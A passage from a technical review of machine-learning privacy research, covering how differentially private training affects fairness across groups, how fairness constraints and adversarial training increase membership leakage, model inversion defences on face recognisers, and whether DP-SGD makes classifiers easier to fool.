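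### Whether the harm comes from the gradient's direction

Later researchers doubted that group size was the main cause. Xu and colleagues found in 2021 that a larger group can lose more accuracy if its gradients are longer. In *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment* (2022), Esipova, Ghomi and colleagues argue that the most important factor is a change in the direction of the batch's total gradient.

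If the gradients of the 8s in the example above point north and those of the other images point east, the total is 203 east and 8 north before clipping, and 203 east and 2 north after it. The total's length hardly changes, but the model now moves three-quarters less in the direction that would help it recognise 8s. A higher learning rate could make up for clipping that only shortened the total, but it can't restore the balance between north and east, and the same distortion recurs at every step.

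To separate clipping's effects on the length and direction of the gradient, Esipova and colleagues trained two networks without noise on a digit dataset with few 8s. The first network's steps had the length of the clipped gradient and the direction of the ordinary one, and it reached 93.5% accuracy on 8s and 99.0% on 2s. The second network's steps had the clipped direction and the ordinary length, and it reached only 84.1% on 8s and 96.8% on 2s.

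This is good evidence that direction matters more than length, but the test leaves out noise. Esipova and colleagues argue that noise does less harm because it averages to zero over many steps. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's results suggest otherwise, since clipping did most of its harm when combined with noise. In Xu and Chen's theory, noise also has a lasting effect on groups with weak features.

Their remedy, DPSGD-Global-Adapt, adapts a method that Bu and colleagues proposed in 2021. It works as follows.

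1. Set a ceiling Z above nearly all gradient lengths.
2. Multiply every gradient by C/Z, where C is the clipping limit, so that all of them shrink by the same factor.
3. Clip any gradient longer than Z to length C.
4. Count, with added noise, how many gradients come near or exceed the ceiling, and move Z up or down for the next step.

With C = 1 and Z = 4, the total in the example becomes 51 east and 2 north, a quarter of its original length in the same direction. The 8s' pull is still only 2.5 times the noise. Ordinary DP-SGD would take the same step with a clipping limit of 4 and a quarter of the learning rate, so much of the method's benefit may come from choosing a high limit automatically.

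Esipova and colleagues tested it on digits at ε = 5.90 and on gender classification of CelebA photos at ε = 2.49. The disadvantaged group in CelebA was people wearing glasses, who appear in 12% of the photos of men and 2% of those of women.

| Accuracy | Digit 2 | Digit 8 | No glasses | Glasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 98.0% | 84.3% | 95.8% | 89.7% |
| DP-SGD | 89.0% | 26.3% | 86.5% | 74.0% |
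| DPSGD-Global-Adapt | 92.0% | 65.5% | 94.2% | 84.5% |

The method removed much of the added harm in both tests, and developers can use it without collecting data on race or sex. It does not correct unfairness that the ordinary model already has.

### Whether tuning removes the harm

Models trained with DP-SGD reached 77% accuracy on the digit 8 in Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's experiment and 26% in Esipova and colleagues'. In both experiments, 8s made up about 1% of the training images and ε was about 6, but the networks and training settings differed. A measured disparity can therefore depend as much on these choices as on the privacy budget.

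De Oliveira, Kaplan and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Fairness Notions under Differential Privacy*, argued that earlier studies had found that differential privacy harmed fairness largely because they reused settings that suited the ordinary model. When they tuned the private models separately, the added unfairness mostly disappeared. They measured performance by AUC-ROC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, while most earlier studies had used accuracy.

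Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, re-analysed their figures and found the evidence less clear. Before separate tuning, private training significantly widened the AUC-ROC gap on only two of the five datasets. Tuning removed the harm on one of them, a dataset for predicting income from US census survey data, but did not reduce the gap on the other, an older income dataset called Adult.

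They then ran a broader test at ε = 5 on six datasets.

- Adult: whether a person earns more than $50,000, compared by sex.
- LSAC: whether a law student passes the bar exam, compared by sex.
- Compas: whether a defendant will be arrested again, compared by sex.
- ACSEmployment: whether a person has a job, comparing the 2% who have difficulty seeing with everyone else.
- CelebA: the gender of a person in a photograph, comparing the 7% who wear glasses with everyone else.
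- MNIST: handwritten digits with about 90% of the 8s removed, comparing 8s with 2s.

For each dataset, Demelius and colleagues compared the best ordinary model, a private model with the same settings, and a private model with settings chosen for private training. They searched up to 384 combinations of learning rate, batch size, number of passes, activation function, optimiser and clipping limit. They still chose the best clipping limit for the private model that reused the ordinary settings, so the comparison was not unfair to it.

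In the table, "no harm" means private training with the ordinary settings did not significantly widen the gap between groups. Where it did, "removed" means tuning brought the gap back to the ordinary model's level, "reduced" means tuning narrowed it, and "stayed" means tuning made no significant difference. Precision is the share of positive predictions that are correct, and AUC-PR combines precision with the share of positive cases the model finds. The last three rows describe the models chosen for overall accuracy.

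| Gap between groups in | Adult | LSAC | Compas | ACSEmployment | CelebA | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | reduced | no harm | removed | no harm | stayed | stayed |
| AUC-ROC | no harm | no harm | removed | stayed | reduced | stayed |
| AUC-PR | no harm | removed | removed | stayed | reduced | reduced |
| Rate of positive decisions | removed | no harm | no harm | stayed | no harm | n/a |
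| Equalised odds | removed | no harm | no harm | stayed | stayed | n/a |
| Precision | no harm | no harm | undefined | no harm | no harm | stayed |

Private training caused harm in 19 of the 33 cases that Demelius and colleagues could test. Tuning removed the harm in six of those cases, reduced it in four and made no significant difference in nine. Each comparison used five runs per model and a 5% significance threshold, with no correction for the number of tests, so one or two of the 19 could be due to chance. Five runs may also be too few to detect a small harm.

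The accuracy gaps, in percentage points, show how much the size of the harm varies.

| Dataset | Ordinary | Private, ordinary settings | Private, tuned | DPSGD-Global-Adapt, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 11.3 | 12.0 | 11.8 | 11.5 |
| Compas | 4.9 | 11.5 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| ACSEmployment | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| CelebA | 5.4 | 9.1 | 9.3 | 8.0 |
| MNIST | 8.8 | 33.4 | 36.3 | 25.6 |

On LSAC, the gap was about 2 points for both the ordinary model and the private model with the same settings.

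The Compas results best support de Oliveira and colleagues' argument. With the ordinary settings, the private model predicted correctly for 54.6% of defendants, barely better than the 52% from predicting that nobody would be arrested again. Tuning raised its accuracy to 64.8%, close to the non-private model's 65.3%, and removed the extra fairness gap, which had come from poor training.

On the image datasets, tuning improved overall accuracy but did not narrow the accuracy gap. It raised the private digit classifier's accuracy from 89.8% to 91.9%, but the classifier was still 36 percentage points less accurate on 8s than on 2s. The disadvantaged group in each image dataset is small and hard to classify, as the explanation based on clipping and noise would predict.

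On ACSEmployment, the effect of private training on fairness depended on the metric. Private training did not widen the accuracy gap between people with and without difficulty seeing, but the equalised odds gap rose from 41.8 points in the ordinary model to 47.7, and was still 47.6 after tuning. A developer who checked only accuracy would have missed both the original equalised odds gap and its increase.

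DPSGD-Global-Adapt did not reliably beat ordinary DP-SGD. After tuning, it significantly narrowed the accuracy gap on only two of the six datasets, CelebA and MNIST. Tuning alone had failed on those two, so the method helped where it was most needed, but the gap on MNIST was still almost three times the non-private model's. Demelius and colleagues tried only clipping limits of 0.01, 0.1 and 1, and a higher limit might have given DP-SGD some of the same gain. The method rarely made fairness or accuracy worse.

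Papernot and Steinke showed in 2021 that tuning can also weaken privacy, because the chosen settings can leak information about the training data. Demelius and colleagues did not count this leakage in their ε of 5. They cite a 2024 analysis by Xiang and colleagues, which found hardly any such leakage in practice. Demelius and colleagues still recommend tuning private models directly, because models with similar accuracy then had more consistent accuracy gaps.

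### Larger datasets, pretrained models and noise on the inputs

Two studies of larger models and datasets found little added disparity. In *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, Berrada and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned large pretrained models privately, and the gaps between demographic groups were no larger for their medical classifiers than for non-private ones. In *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models for medical imaging*, Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues (2024) found much the same for private models trained on a large set of chest X-rays. These results fit the pattern that Mangold and colleagues proved for simpler models.

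Small networks can also avoid the harm when the groups are large. Naidu (2026), in *Privacy Cost as Equity Input*, trained networks with 50 different random seeds at each of several privacy budgets. One task was to predict whether a defendant would reoffend, and the groups were African-American defendants and others. Another was to tell professors from nurses by their online biographies, and the groups were men and women. The table gives the equalised odds gap in percentage points, with accuracy in brackets.

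| Task | Ordinary | ε = 10 | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | 24.6 (68.2%) | 24.2 (67.9%) | 23.9 (67.8%) | 13.4 (59.0%) |
| Professor or nurse | 7.0 (96.0%) | 7.5 (96.3%) | 8.7 (94.4%) | 7.8 (56.0%) |

Between ε = 1 and ε = 10, private training changed the gap by less than 2 points. At ε = 0.1, the gap in predicted reoffending fell by almost half, but only because the model was much less accurate. In a third test, on 50,000 US census survey records, the racial gap in how often the model predicted an income above $50,000 fell from 5.8 points to 3.9 at ε = 1. Naidu used the same training settings throughout, so the ordinary models may not have performed as well as they could, which would make the loss in performance from private training look smaller than it is.

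Noise can improve fairness when developers add it to sensitive attributes instead of to the gradients. In *Fairness risk and its privacy-enabled solution in AI-driven robotic applications*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot that had to deliver a confidential document to one of two human-resources officers, whose offices were equally far away. The robot chose its route with a GPT model, which received the officers' names, ages and backgrounds. It consistently picked "Mary, 55 years old, American" over "Tom, 25 years old, Asian", which gave Mary all the extra work. Randomising gender, age and race before the model received them made the choices more even, and the effect grew with more noise. Liu, Yu and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, the privacy budget for the attribute limits the unfairness. Unlike DP-SGD, which protects the training data from outsiders,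 this method protects a person's attributes from the decision-maker. It also removes information that some decisions need, such as a patient's sex in a diagnosis.

### Leakage caused by fairness constraints

Fairness constraints can also reduce privacy. Chang and Shokri (2021), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness*, found that models trained under them can leak more about their training data, most of all about the disadvantaged group. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy and Fairness in Federated Learning*, attribute this to overfitting. The constraint requires the model to perform equally well on a group with too few records to learn from, so the model memorises those records.

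For example, suppose a model is 90% accurate for a large group and 70% accurate for a group with 50 training records, both on the training data and on new people. A fairness constraint then requires equal accuracy on the training data. The small group has too few records for the model to find a better general rule, so it memorises 10 more of them. Its accuracy for that group rises to 90% on the training data but stays at 70% on new people. An attacker who guesses that a person was in the training data whenever the model is right about them will now identify 90% of the people in the small group who were in the data, and wrongly flag 70% of those who weren't. With equal numbers of each, the attacker is right 60% of the time, up from 50%. For the large group, the attacker is still right 50% of the time.

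The measured privacy risk of a fairness-constrained model depends on the attack used to test it. Tian and colleagues (*When Fairness Meets Privacy*, 2024) found that standard attacks based on a model's scores were ineffective against fairness-constrained models that make yes-or-no decisions. They built a stronger attack that compares the constrained model's predictions with those of the original, unconstrained model. An attacker would need access to both models, which customers may have if a company replaces a biased model with a corrected one.

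Efforts to make a model fair can also create a privacy risk before training starts. Chen and colleagues point out that developers usually need to know how the data are distributed across groups before they can correct a bias. Esipova and colleagues note that collecting group labels exposes people to further harm if there is a security breach.

A developer can limit the leakage by imposing the fairness constraint as part of differentially private training, as Yaghini and colleagues' RaCO-DP does. The privacy guarantee then covers the constraint's effect, so ε limits the leakage from every record even if the constraint encourages memorisation.

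### Unequal privacy risk within private models

The same ε applies to every record, but it is only an upper limit on leakage, and some groups may be closer to it than others. In *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured how much actual leakage differs between groups, using the attacker's advantage (2 × accuracy − 1), which is 0% for guessing and 100% for a perfect attack. The disparity is the advantage against the most exposed group minus the advantage against the least exposed.

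Earlier audits used one cut-off for everyone, or one for each group, to decide whether the model's loss on a record was low enough to suggest that the record was in the training data. Yang and colleagues set a separate cut-off for each record.

1. Flip a coin for every record, then train one model on the records that came up heads and another on the rest.
2. Repeat with new coin flips until there are 400 models.
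3. For each record, compare its loss in the models that trained on it with its loss in the models that did not, and choose the cut-off that separates them best.

Two ways of auditing a digit classifier led to opposite conclusions about whether DP-SGD made exposure more equal. With a single cut-off, the disparity between digits was 2.5 points for ordinary training and 2.6 for DP-SGD, which suggests that DP-SGD made exposure slightly less equal. The record-by-record audit found larger disparities, 4.9 points for ordinary training and 3.5 for DP-SGD, so DP-SGD had made exposure more equal.

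At ε = 10, DP-SGD reduced the disparity by 28% to 36% on all four datasets Yang and colleagues studied, and stronger privacy reduced it further. The remaining differences were small. A disparity of 3.5 points means that the attack was right about 1.8 points more often for the most exposed digit than for the least exposed, and on Adult the disparity was only 0.27 points. But these figures measure the attack's average success, not its success at a low false-positive rate.

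Yang and colleagues found that groups whose gradients contribute more to training also face greater privacy risk. They therefore designed DP-SGD-S, which clips those groups' gradients more tightly and sets a higher clipping limit for the others.

| | MNIST | Adult | Law | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disparity in exposure, ordinary training | 4.92 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 1.75 |
| Disparity in exposure, DP-SGD | 3.54 | 0.27 | 0.59 | 1.19 |
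| Disparity in exposure, DP-SGD-S | 2.92 | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.74 |
| Accuracy, DP-SGD | 94.5% | 84.9% | 89.7% | 86.8% |
| Accuracy, DP-SGD-S | 92.6% | 84.9% | 89.6% | 84.6% |

In more than 90% of cases, the method did not increase the exposure of the groups that were already better protected. It reduced accuracy by about 2 points on the two image datasets, MNIST and UTKFace (a collection of face photographs).

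The remedies for unequal accuracy and unequal exposure conflict. A group that the model finds hard to learn tends to have long gradients. Esipova and colleagues restore the influence of long gradients to help the model learn the group, whereas Yang and colleagues reduce the influence of such groups so that the model memorises them less. Yang and colleagues found that DP-SGD-S neither worsened nor removed the gaps between groups in accuracy and positive decisions. A developer who must equalise both accuracy and exposure may need more data from the group that is hard to learn, because changing the clipping limit helps one goal but harms the other.

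### Judging a privacy budget by its cost to each group

Naidu proposes choosing ε by comparing what each group gains from a model with the privacy it loses. The measure, called the Privacy-Cost Equity Ratio, is

ratio for a group = rate of positive decisions / overfitting gap,

where the overfitting gap is the model's accuracy on the group's training records minus its accuracy on new people from the group. The gap stands in for exposure because it limits how well a simple membership attack can do, as the example of the small group showed. An auditor needs only each group's accuracy on training and test data and its rate of positive decisions. If the gap is below 0.1 percentage points, the formula uses 0.1 points instead, to avoid dividing by a number near zero.

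In the biographies data, the ordinary model labelled 86% of men and 33% of women as professors. Its overfitting gap was 2.9 points for men and 4.5 for women. The ratio of the labelling rate to the overfitting gap is about 29 for men and 7.5 for women, so women faced more privacy risk and received less of the benefit. Naidu argues that a group that involuntarily bears more privacy risk is owed more benefit in return, and presents this as one ethical position among several. The ratios and the rates of positive decisions can both be equal across groups only if the overfitting gaps are equal too, and DP-SGD does not ensure that.

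The measure has a serious flaw as a guide to choosing ε. Private training shrinks the overfitting gaps, and dividing by smaller gaps makes the ratios, and the difference between them, larger. In the biographies data at ε = 0.5, the gaps fell to 0.36 points for men and 0.54 for women, so both groups were much better protected than without private training. Yet the average difference between the ratios rose from 22 to 349, which makes the private model look 16 times less equitable. On Adult, compared by race, training without privacy was best by this measure, while an ε of 5 or 10 was best by the gap in positive decisions.

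There is also little evidence that the measure tracks real exposure. When Naidu attacked the models directly, the attacks did barely better than guessing, and at ε = 0.1 the overfitting gaps were too small for the ratio to be informative. Naidu reports that African-American defendants in the reoffending data were more exposed and worse treated. But at ε = 5 the average overfitting gap was the same for African-American defendants as for everyone else, at 0.65 points, and at ε = 10 it was slightly smaller for African-American defendants. The ratios differed because of how often the model predicted that African-American defendants would reoffend. Yang and colleagues' measure is easier to interpret because it compares the groups' exposure directly and moves towards zero as protection improves for everyone.

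## Experiments on robustness and privacy

A fairness constraint can make a model memorise the records of a small group. Adversarial training creates a similar pressure to memorise every record, because the model has to classify each training example and all slightly altered versions of it correctly. Since 2019, researchers have tested whether adversarial training makes training data easier to identify, and whether private training makes models easier to fool.

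### Membership inference against robust models

Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, trained classifiers with six defences against altered inputs, then ran membership inference attacks on them. Three of the defences were forms of adversarial training, including Mądry and colleagues' method. The other three were certified methods, which compute an upper limit on the loss over all allowed alterations and train the network to lower it.

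The tests used four datasets: Yale Face (1,900 training photographs of 38 people), Fashion-MNIST (60,000 small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10, and smartphone motion readings used to predict whether the owner was walking, sitting or lying down. The attacker guessed that a record was in the training data when the model was confident enough about its correct label. A stronger version of the attack measured that confidence on an altered copy of the record. The table gives the share of correct guesses for the most successful attack on the leakiest defence of each kind, compared with 50% for random guessing.

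| Training data | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Certified training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yale Face | 55.9% | 68.8% | 76.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 57.1% | 64.5% | 52.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 57.4% | 75.7% | not tested on the full data |
| Smartphone motion | 55.4% | 60.1% | not tested |

On CIFAR-10, the attacker's advantage, a measure of leakage, rose from 15% to 51%, or 3.5 times. On Yale Face, it rose 4.5 times with the certified method that leaked the most. The increase also depended on the defence. On Fashion-MNIST, two of the three forms of adversarial training raised the attack's accuracy by only about 2 percentage points.

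### The gap between training and test performance

Robust training can enforce correct answers only near the training examples, and the robustness often fails to carry over to new ones. Mądry and colleagues' method produced a CIFAR-10 network that classified 96% of altered training images correctly, but only 47% of altered test images. An attacker who alters each image and guesses "member" whenever the network still classifies it correctly would be right about 75% of the time (50% plus half the 49-point difference). This rule accounts for nearly all the leakage in the table. The ordinary network classified 100% of unaltered training images and 95% of unaltered test images correctly, so the same rule applied to unaltered images would be right only 52.5% of the time.

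Robust networks also depend more on individual records. Song and colleagues removed 60 images from the CIFAR-10 training set, ten at a time, retrained the network each time and measured how much its confidence about the removed images changed. The changes were larger for the robust network than for the ordinary one.

Leakage also grew with the size of the alterations that networks were trained to resist. The table shows results for CIFAR-10 networks trained against alterations of different sizes, measured in steps on a pixel's 255-step brightness scale. Robust accuracy is measured on alterations of the size used in training.

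| Largest alteration in training | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | n/a | 57.4% |
| 2 steps | 93.7% | 82.2% | 66.5% |
| 4 steps | 91.2% | 70.0% | 72.4% |
| 8 steps | 87.3% | 46.6% | 75.7% |

Ordinary accuracy on new images fell as leakage rose, so some of the leakage could come from a general loss of accuracy. A smaller experiment with 10,000 CIFAR-10 images helps to separate the two. An ordinary network reached 71.8% accuracy on new images, and the attack on it was right 71.5% of the time. A certified network trained against very small alterations was slightly more accurate, at 73.1%, but the attack on it was right 76.2% of the time. Robust training therefore increased leakage by about 5 points without any loss of accuracy.

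The certified networks on Fashion-MNIST leaked less than the ordinary one because they fit their training data poorly. They classified only 75% to 90% of their training images correctly, compared with 100% for the ordinary network, and were almost as accurate on new images, so the attacker had little difference to exploit. When Song and colleagues used certified training on a task that the network could fit, leakage rose again.

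If the gap causes the leakage, a method that makes robustness carry over to new inputs should reduce the leakage. Song and colleagues tested this with a penalty that pushes the network's outputs on original and altered images towards the same distribution.

| | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yale Face, adversarial training | 96.7% | 77.6% | 68.8% |
| Yale Face, with the penalty | 94.8% | 88.5% | 63.1% |
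| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial training | 90.9% | 68.1% | 64.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, with the penalty | 87.0% | 78.7% | 51.5% |

On both datasets, the networks became more robust and leaked less. The Fashion-MNIST network leaked less than the ordinary one but was 5 points less accurate. On Yale Face, the attacker's advantage was still more than twice as large as against the ordinary network. The conflict therefore depends at least partly on the training method. Song and colleagues left open whether the conflict is fundamental, and Strobel and Shokri still considered the question open in 2022.

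### The size of the alteration and of the dataset

Hayes (2020), in *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning*, proved that adversarial training can either raise or lower leakage, even for a simple linear classifier. The classifier learns from n records in two classes. Each feature has mean +μ in one class and −μ in the other, with standard deviation σ. Hayes measured leakage by the loss gap, the average loss on new records minus the average loss on training records.

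Hayes derived exact formulas for the loss gap with ordinary training and with adversarial training against alterations of up to r per feature. Dividing the second by the first gives

robust gap / ordinary gap = e^(−n·r(r + 2μ)/2σ²) + e^(−n·r(r − 2μ)/2σ²) − 1.

A ratio above 1 means that adversarial training increases leakage. For weak features, with μ equal to a tenth of σ, the formula gives these ratios.

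| Training records | Small alteration (r = μ/2) | Large alteration (r = 2μ) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.94 | 0.14 |
| 200 | 1.4 | below 0.001 |
| 500 | 5.6 | below 0.001 |

When input perturbations are small, adversarial training reduces leakage only if there are few training records. The gaps for adversarial and ordinary training both shrink to zero as the data grow, but the ordinary gap shrinks faster, so the ratio of the adversarial gap to the ordinary one rises.

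Robustness to the large alteration is meaningless, although this setting appears to allow both properties. Moving every feature by 2μ turns an average record of one class into an average record of the other, so a model that kept its original prediction would be wrong. Hayes accepts that "adversarial examples" is a misnomer for such inputs and interprets the result as being about training procedures.

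Experiments on CIFAR-10 followed the pattern for small alterations. With 200 to 500 training images and alterations of up to 8 steps, robust networks leaked less than ordinary ones. As the training set grew, leakage fell for both, but it fell faster for the ordinary networks, until the robust ones leaked more. Few developers would deploy an image classifier trained on 500 images, so in practice robust training usually increases this kind of leakage.

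### Reconstructing faces from a model

Model inversion, unlike membership inference, tries to recover what the training data looked like. In its modern form, the attacker has a full copy of a face-recognition model and an image generator trained on other faces, and searches for a generated face that the model identifies with high confidence as the target person. A separate classifier is then used to check whether the result looks like that person. The generated face resembles someone in the training data but is not necessarily a copy of any one photograph.

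Developers of defences against model inversion have often assumed that models leak training images because they store too much information about them. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) tested this assumption in three ways in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*.

- They measured the statistical dependence between the training images and the networks' internal representations. Several successful defences hardly reduced it, and a version of one defence that did reduce it protected the images less well.
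- They shuffled the labels, so that a network could learn its training set only by rote. It memorised 99.6% of the labels, but inversion failed.
- They deleted more than 97% of the pixels in each training image before training. The attack still reconstructed 59% of the identities, compared with 63% for a network of similar accuracy trained on the full images.

The second test also shows that a model can leak one kind of information without the other. A network that reproduces 99.6% of its shuffled training labels but almost none of the labels for new images would reveal membership nearly perfectly, yet the attacker could not reconstruct a face from it. Protection against one attack is therefore weak evidence of protection against the other.

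Torp and colleagues attribute the defences' success to the kind of pattern a network uses. Robust features, such as the shape of a nose, survive small alterations and are usually visible to people. Non-robust features also help to identify a person, but people can't see them and a tiny alteration can erase them. If a network relies on non-robust features, an attacker has little to reconstruct a recognisable face from. The table shows results for a large network trained on FaceScrub, a collection of celebrity photographs, with no defence and with three defences that aim to reduce stored information. Robust accuracy is measured with alterations of about an eighth of one brightness step.

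| Defence | Faces reconstructed | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 95.8% | 89.9% |
| BiDO | 78% | 92.8% | 84.7% |
| MID | 39% | 95.0% | 77.0% |
| TL-DMI | 19% | 91.1% | 0.0% |

Across two datasets and two network designs, robust accuracy at several alteration sizes predicted about 95% of the variation in leakage among these models. A one-point reduction in reconstruction was associated with a loss of 0.31 to 5.4 points of robust accuracy, depending on the size of the alteration. The 5.4-point estimate is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2.9 to 58.

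To test cause and effect, Torp and colleagues reversed adversarial training. They altered an image of one person until the network classified it as another, then trained the network to label the altered image as the second person, which rewards using non-robust features. They randomly assigned five of ten networks to this treatment. Reconstruction fell from 84% to 6.5%.

These defences give up only a limited amount of robustness, though. Every model, including the undefended one, had a robust accuracy of zero against alterations of 8 steps, the usual size in such tests. The trade-off was measured for alterations at most one-twelfth that size. A developer who needed real resistance to attack would have to use adversarial training anyway, and would then have the opposite problem, a network full of visible features.

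### How the inversion test changes the answer

The original study found that its equation did not fit newer defences designed to obstruct the attacker's search. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) suspected that those defences had blocked one fixed attack without removing the leak. They changed two routine settings of the attack's search and tested 13 kinds of model. For every kind except the deliberately non-robust one, the reconstruction rate on FaceScrub rose to between 1.16 and 6.59 times the rate in standard tests.

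A second classifier, trained adversarially, also evaluated the same reconstructed faces. The usual evaluator had ordinary training. The table gives the share of FaceScrub identities reconstructed.

| Model | Standard attack, usual judge | Adapted attack, usual judge | Standard attack, robust judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82% | 97% | 46% |
| NegLS | 11% | 69% | 7% |
| Trap-MID | 40% | 87% | 23% |
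| Strong adversarial training | 43% | 63% | 90% |
| Deliberately non-robust training | 6% | 6% | 4% |

NegLS and Trap-MID, two defences that obstruct the search, lost most of their apparent protection. The non-robust network kept its protection and was still 94.1% accurate, compared with 94.3% for the undefended network.

Adversarial training cut the reconstruction rate from 82% to 43% when measured by the usual judge, but raised it from 46% to 90% when measured by the robust judge. Smith and colleagues treat neither judge as definitive. A third measure is the distance between the reconstructed face and the person's real photographs in a face-recognition network. Under the standard attack, this distance was slightly smaller than for the undefended model after mild adversarial training and slightly larger after strong adversarial training. It is therefore less certain that robust training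 makes faces easier to reconstruct than that it makes membership easier to infer.

Smith and colleagues then fitted an equation relating leakage to robustness on the undefended model and the three defences in the earlier table, and used it to predict leakage in the other models. With the standard attack and judge, the equation explained about 60% of the variation in leakage. With the adapted attack and the robust judge, it explained 74%, and the typical error fell from 28 points to 16. Robustness is a useful warning sign but too imprecise to replace testing a model directly. Most of the improvement came from the robust judge alone, which may favour robust models because it relies on the same kind of feature.

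### Outdated attacks and what differential privacy guarantees

The membership inference results for robust models date from 2019 and 2020 and used weak, average-case attacks. Song and colleagues and Hayes applied one cut-off to many records and reported the average share of correct guesses. Hayes described the attacks of the time as "quite weak". In *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, Song and Mittal (2020) warned that tests reporting only aggregate results may severely underestimate the risk, and proposed a risk score for each record.

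Attack accuracy also varied widely between classes, which the averages do not show. The best attack on the robust CIFAR-10 network was right 91% of the time for one class of image and 69% for another. Stronger attacks would probably find more leakage in both robust and ordinary models, so the factor of 3.5 for CIFAR-10 is a poor estimate of the difference today. The direction of the effect is better supported, because it held on four datasets, grew with the size of the alteration and follows from a measurable gap in performance.

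Differential privacy limits leakage whatever the attack, and adversarial training does not weaken this limit if it runs inside DP-SGD. Each adversarial example depends only on its original record and the current model, which the privacy accounting already covers. DP-SGD can therefore clip each adversarial example's gradient and add noise as usual, without changing ε.

Under DP-SGD, the best possible attacker is right in a share Φ(μ/2) of cases, where μ is Gomez and colleagues' measure of protection and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. This limit is 55% at ε = 1 and 80% at ε = 8. No attack could reach the 75.7% that Song and colleagues measured on the robust CIFAR-10 network at ε = 1, but the guarantee alone would not rule it out at ε = 8.

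Differential privacy protects less directly against model inversion. The guarantee usually applies to one photograph, while inversion recovers a likeness that the model learned from all of a person's photographs. In Yale Face, each person had 50 training images. With δ = 0, a guarantee of ε = 1 for each image amounts to ε = 50 for the person, which is almost no protection. A developer who wants a guarantee against inversion has to define it per person instead of per image.

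### Whether DP-SGD makes models easier to fool

Private training can weaken robustness. In *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets (2020) trained the same small network on handwritten digits with ordinary SGD and with DP-SGD at ε below 5. On clean images, the private network was 2.6 points less accurate (96.5% against 99.1%). When an attacker could change each pixel by up to a tenth of the brightness range, the gap grew to 19.6 points (60.9% against 80.4%). The private network was also less accurate on images with ordinary corruption such as blur, fog and snow, by 16 points on average. On brightened images, it scored 28% against 97%.

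These gaps are much larger than the loss of ordinary accuracy, which suggests a separate effect on robustness. On CIFAR-10, the private network was 11 points less accurate on clean images, so Tursynbek and colleagues judged that comparing accuracy under attack would be uninformative. They measured the average distance from an image to the nearest point where the network's answer changes, and found it was about 11% shorter for the private network.

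Very high clipping limits, which also add more noise, seemed to make private networks more robust. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger, 2021) attributed this to gradient masking. Many attacks follow the network's gradients to find a harmful alteration. If training leaves most of those gradients at zero and the rest extremely large, these attacks fail and the network looks robust. With a clipping limit of 10 and strong noise, the gradient-based attack stalled, but an attack that used only the network's decisions fooled the private network on 98% of images, compared with 19% for the ordinary one.

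Boenisch and colleagues concluded that private networks are generally less robust, but their figures show how much robustness depends on settings that leave ε unchanged. The table gives the size of alteration needed to fool each of their two networks on every test image, so a larger number means a more robust network. The private networks all had the same noise multiplier, 1.3, and therefore the same ε.

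| Training | First network (LeNet) | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.21 | 1.20 |
| Private, clipping limit 1 | 1.06 | 1.37 |
| Private, clipping limit 5 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Private, clipping limit 10 | 0.83 | 0.45 |

Compared with ordinary training, private training made the second network harder to fool at one clipping limit and much easier to fool at another.

Bu and Zhang (2022), in *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models*, argue that poor settings explain most of the earlier results. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers at ε = 2, without adversarial training, and varied only the learning rate. Robust accuracy against alterations of up to 2 steps ranged from 27% to 81%, while ordinary accuracy stayed between 84% and 93%. The table compares private and non-private models when a developer picks the learning rate for robust accuracy or for ordinary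 accuracy.

| Learning rate chosen for | Private: ordinary accuracy | Private: robust accuracy | Non-private: ordinary accuracy | Non-private: robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary accuracy | 92.7% | 27.0% | 94.6% | 55.9% |
| Best robust accuracy | 89.5% | 81.0% | 94.3% | 79.6% |

A developer who tunes only for ordinary accuracy would conclude that privacy halves robustness. One who tunes for robustness would find no conflict between privacy and robustness, though the private model would be 5 points less accurate on unaltered images.

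The clipping limit and the learning rate may affect robustness for the same reason. When the limit is below nearly all gradient lengths, raising it tenfold has the same effect as raising the learning rate tenfold. In both experiments, larger steps produced more fragile networks, which agrees with Xu and Chen's theory that noise accumulated in the weights can make a network fragile.

Bu and Zhang also proved that a private linear classifier can be more robust than an ordinary one. In their example, one class is tightly clustered and the other is widely spread. The most accurate boundary lies close to the tight class, so a small change to the input can push many of its members across. In ordinary training, examples from the spread-out class have longer gradients, which pull the boundary towards the tight class. Clipping to a small limit makes all gradients equally long, so the boundary settles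 further from the tight class. The model becomes more robust but makes more mistakes on the spread-out class, which was already the harder one. The proof covers a model that learns only the position of the boundary, and it leaves out the noise that private training adds.

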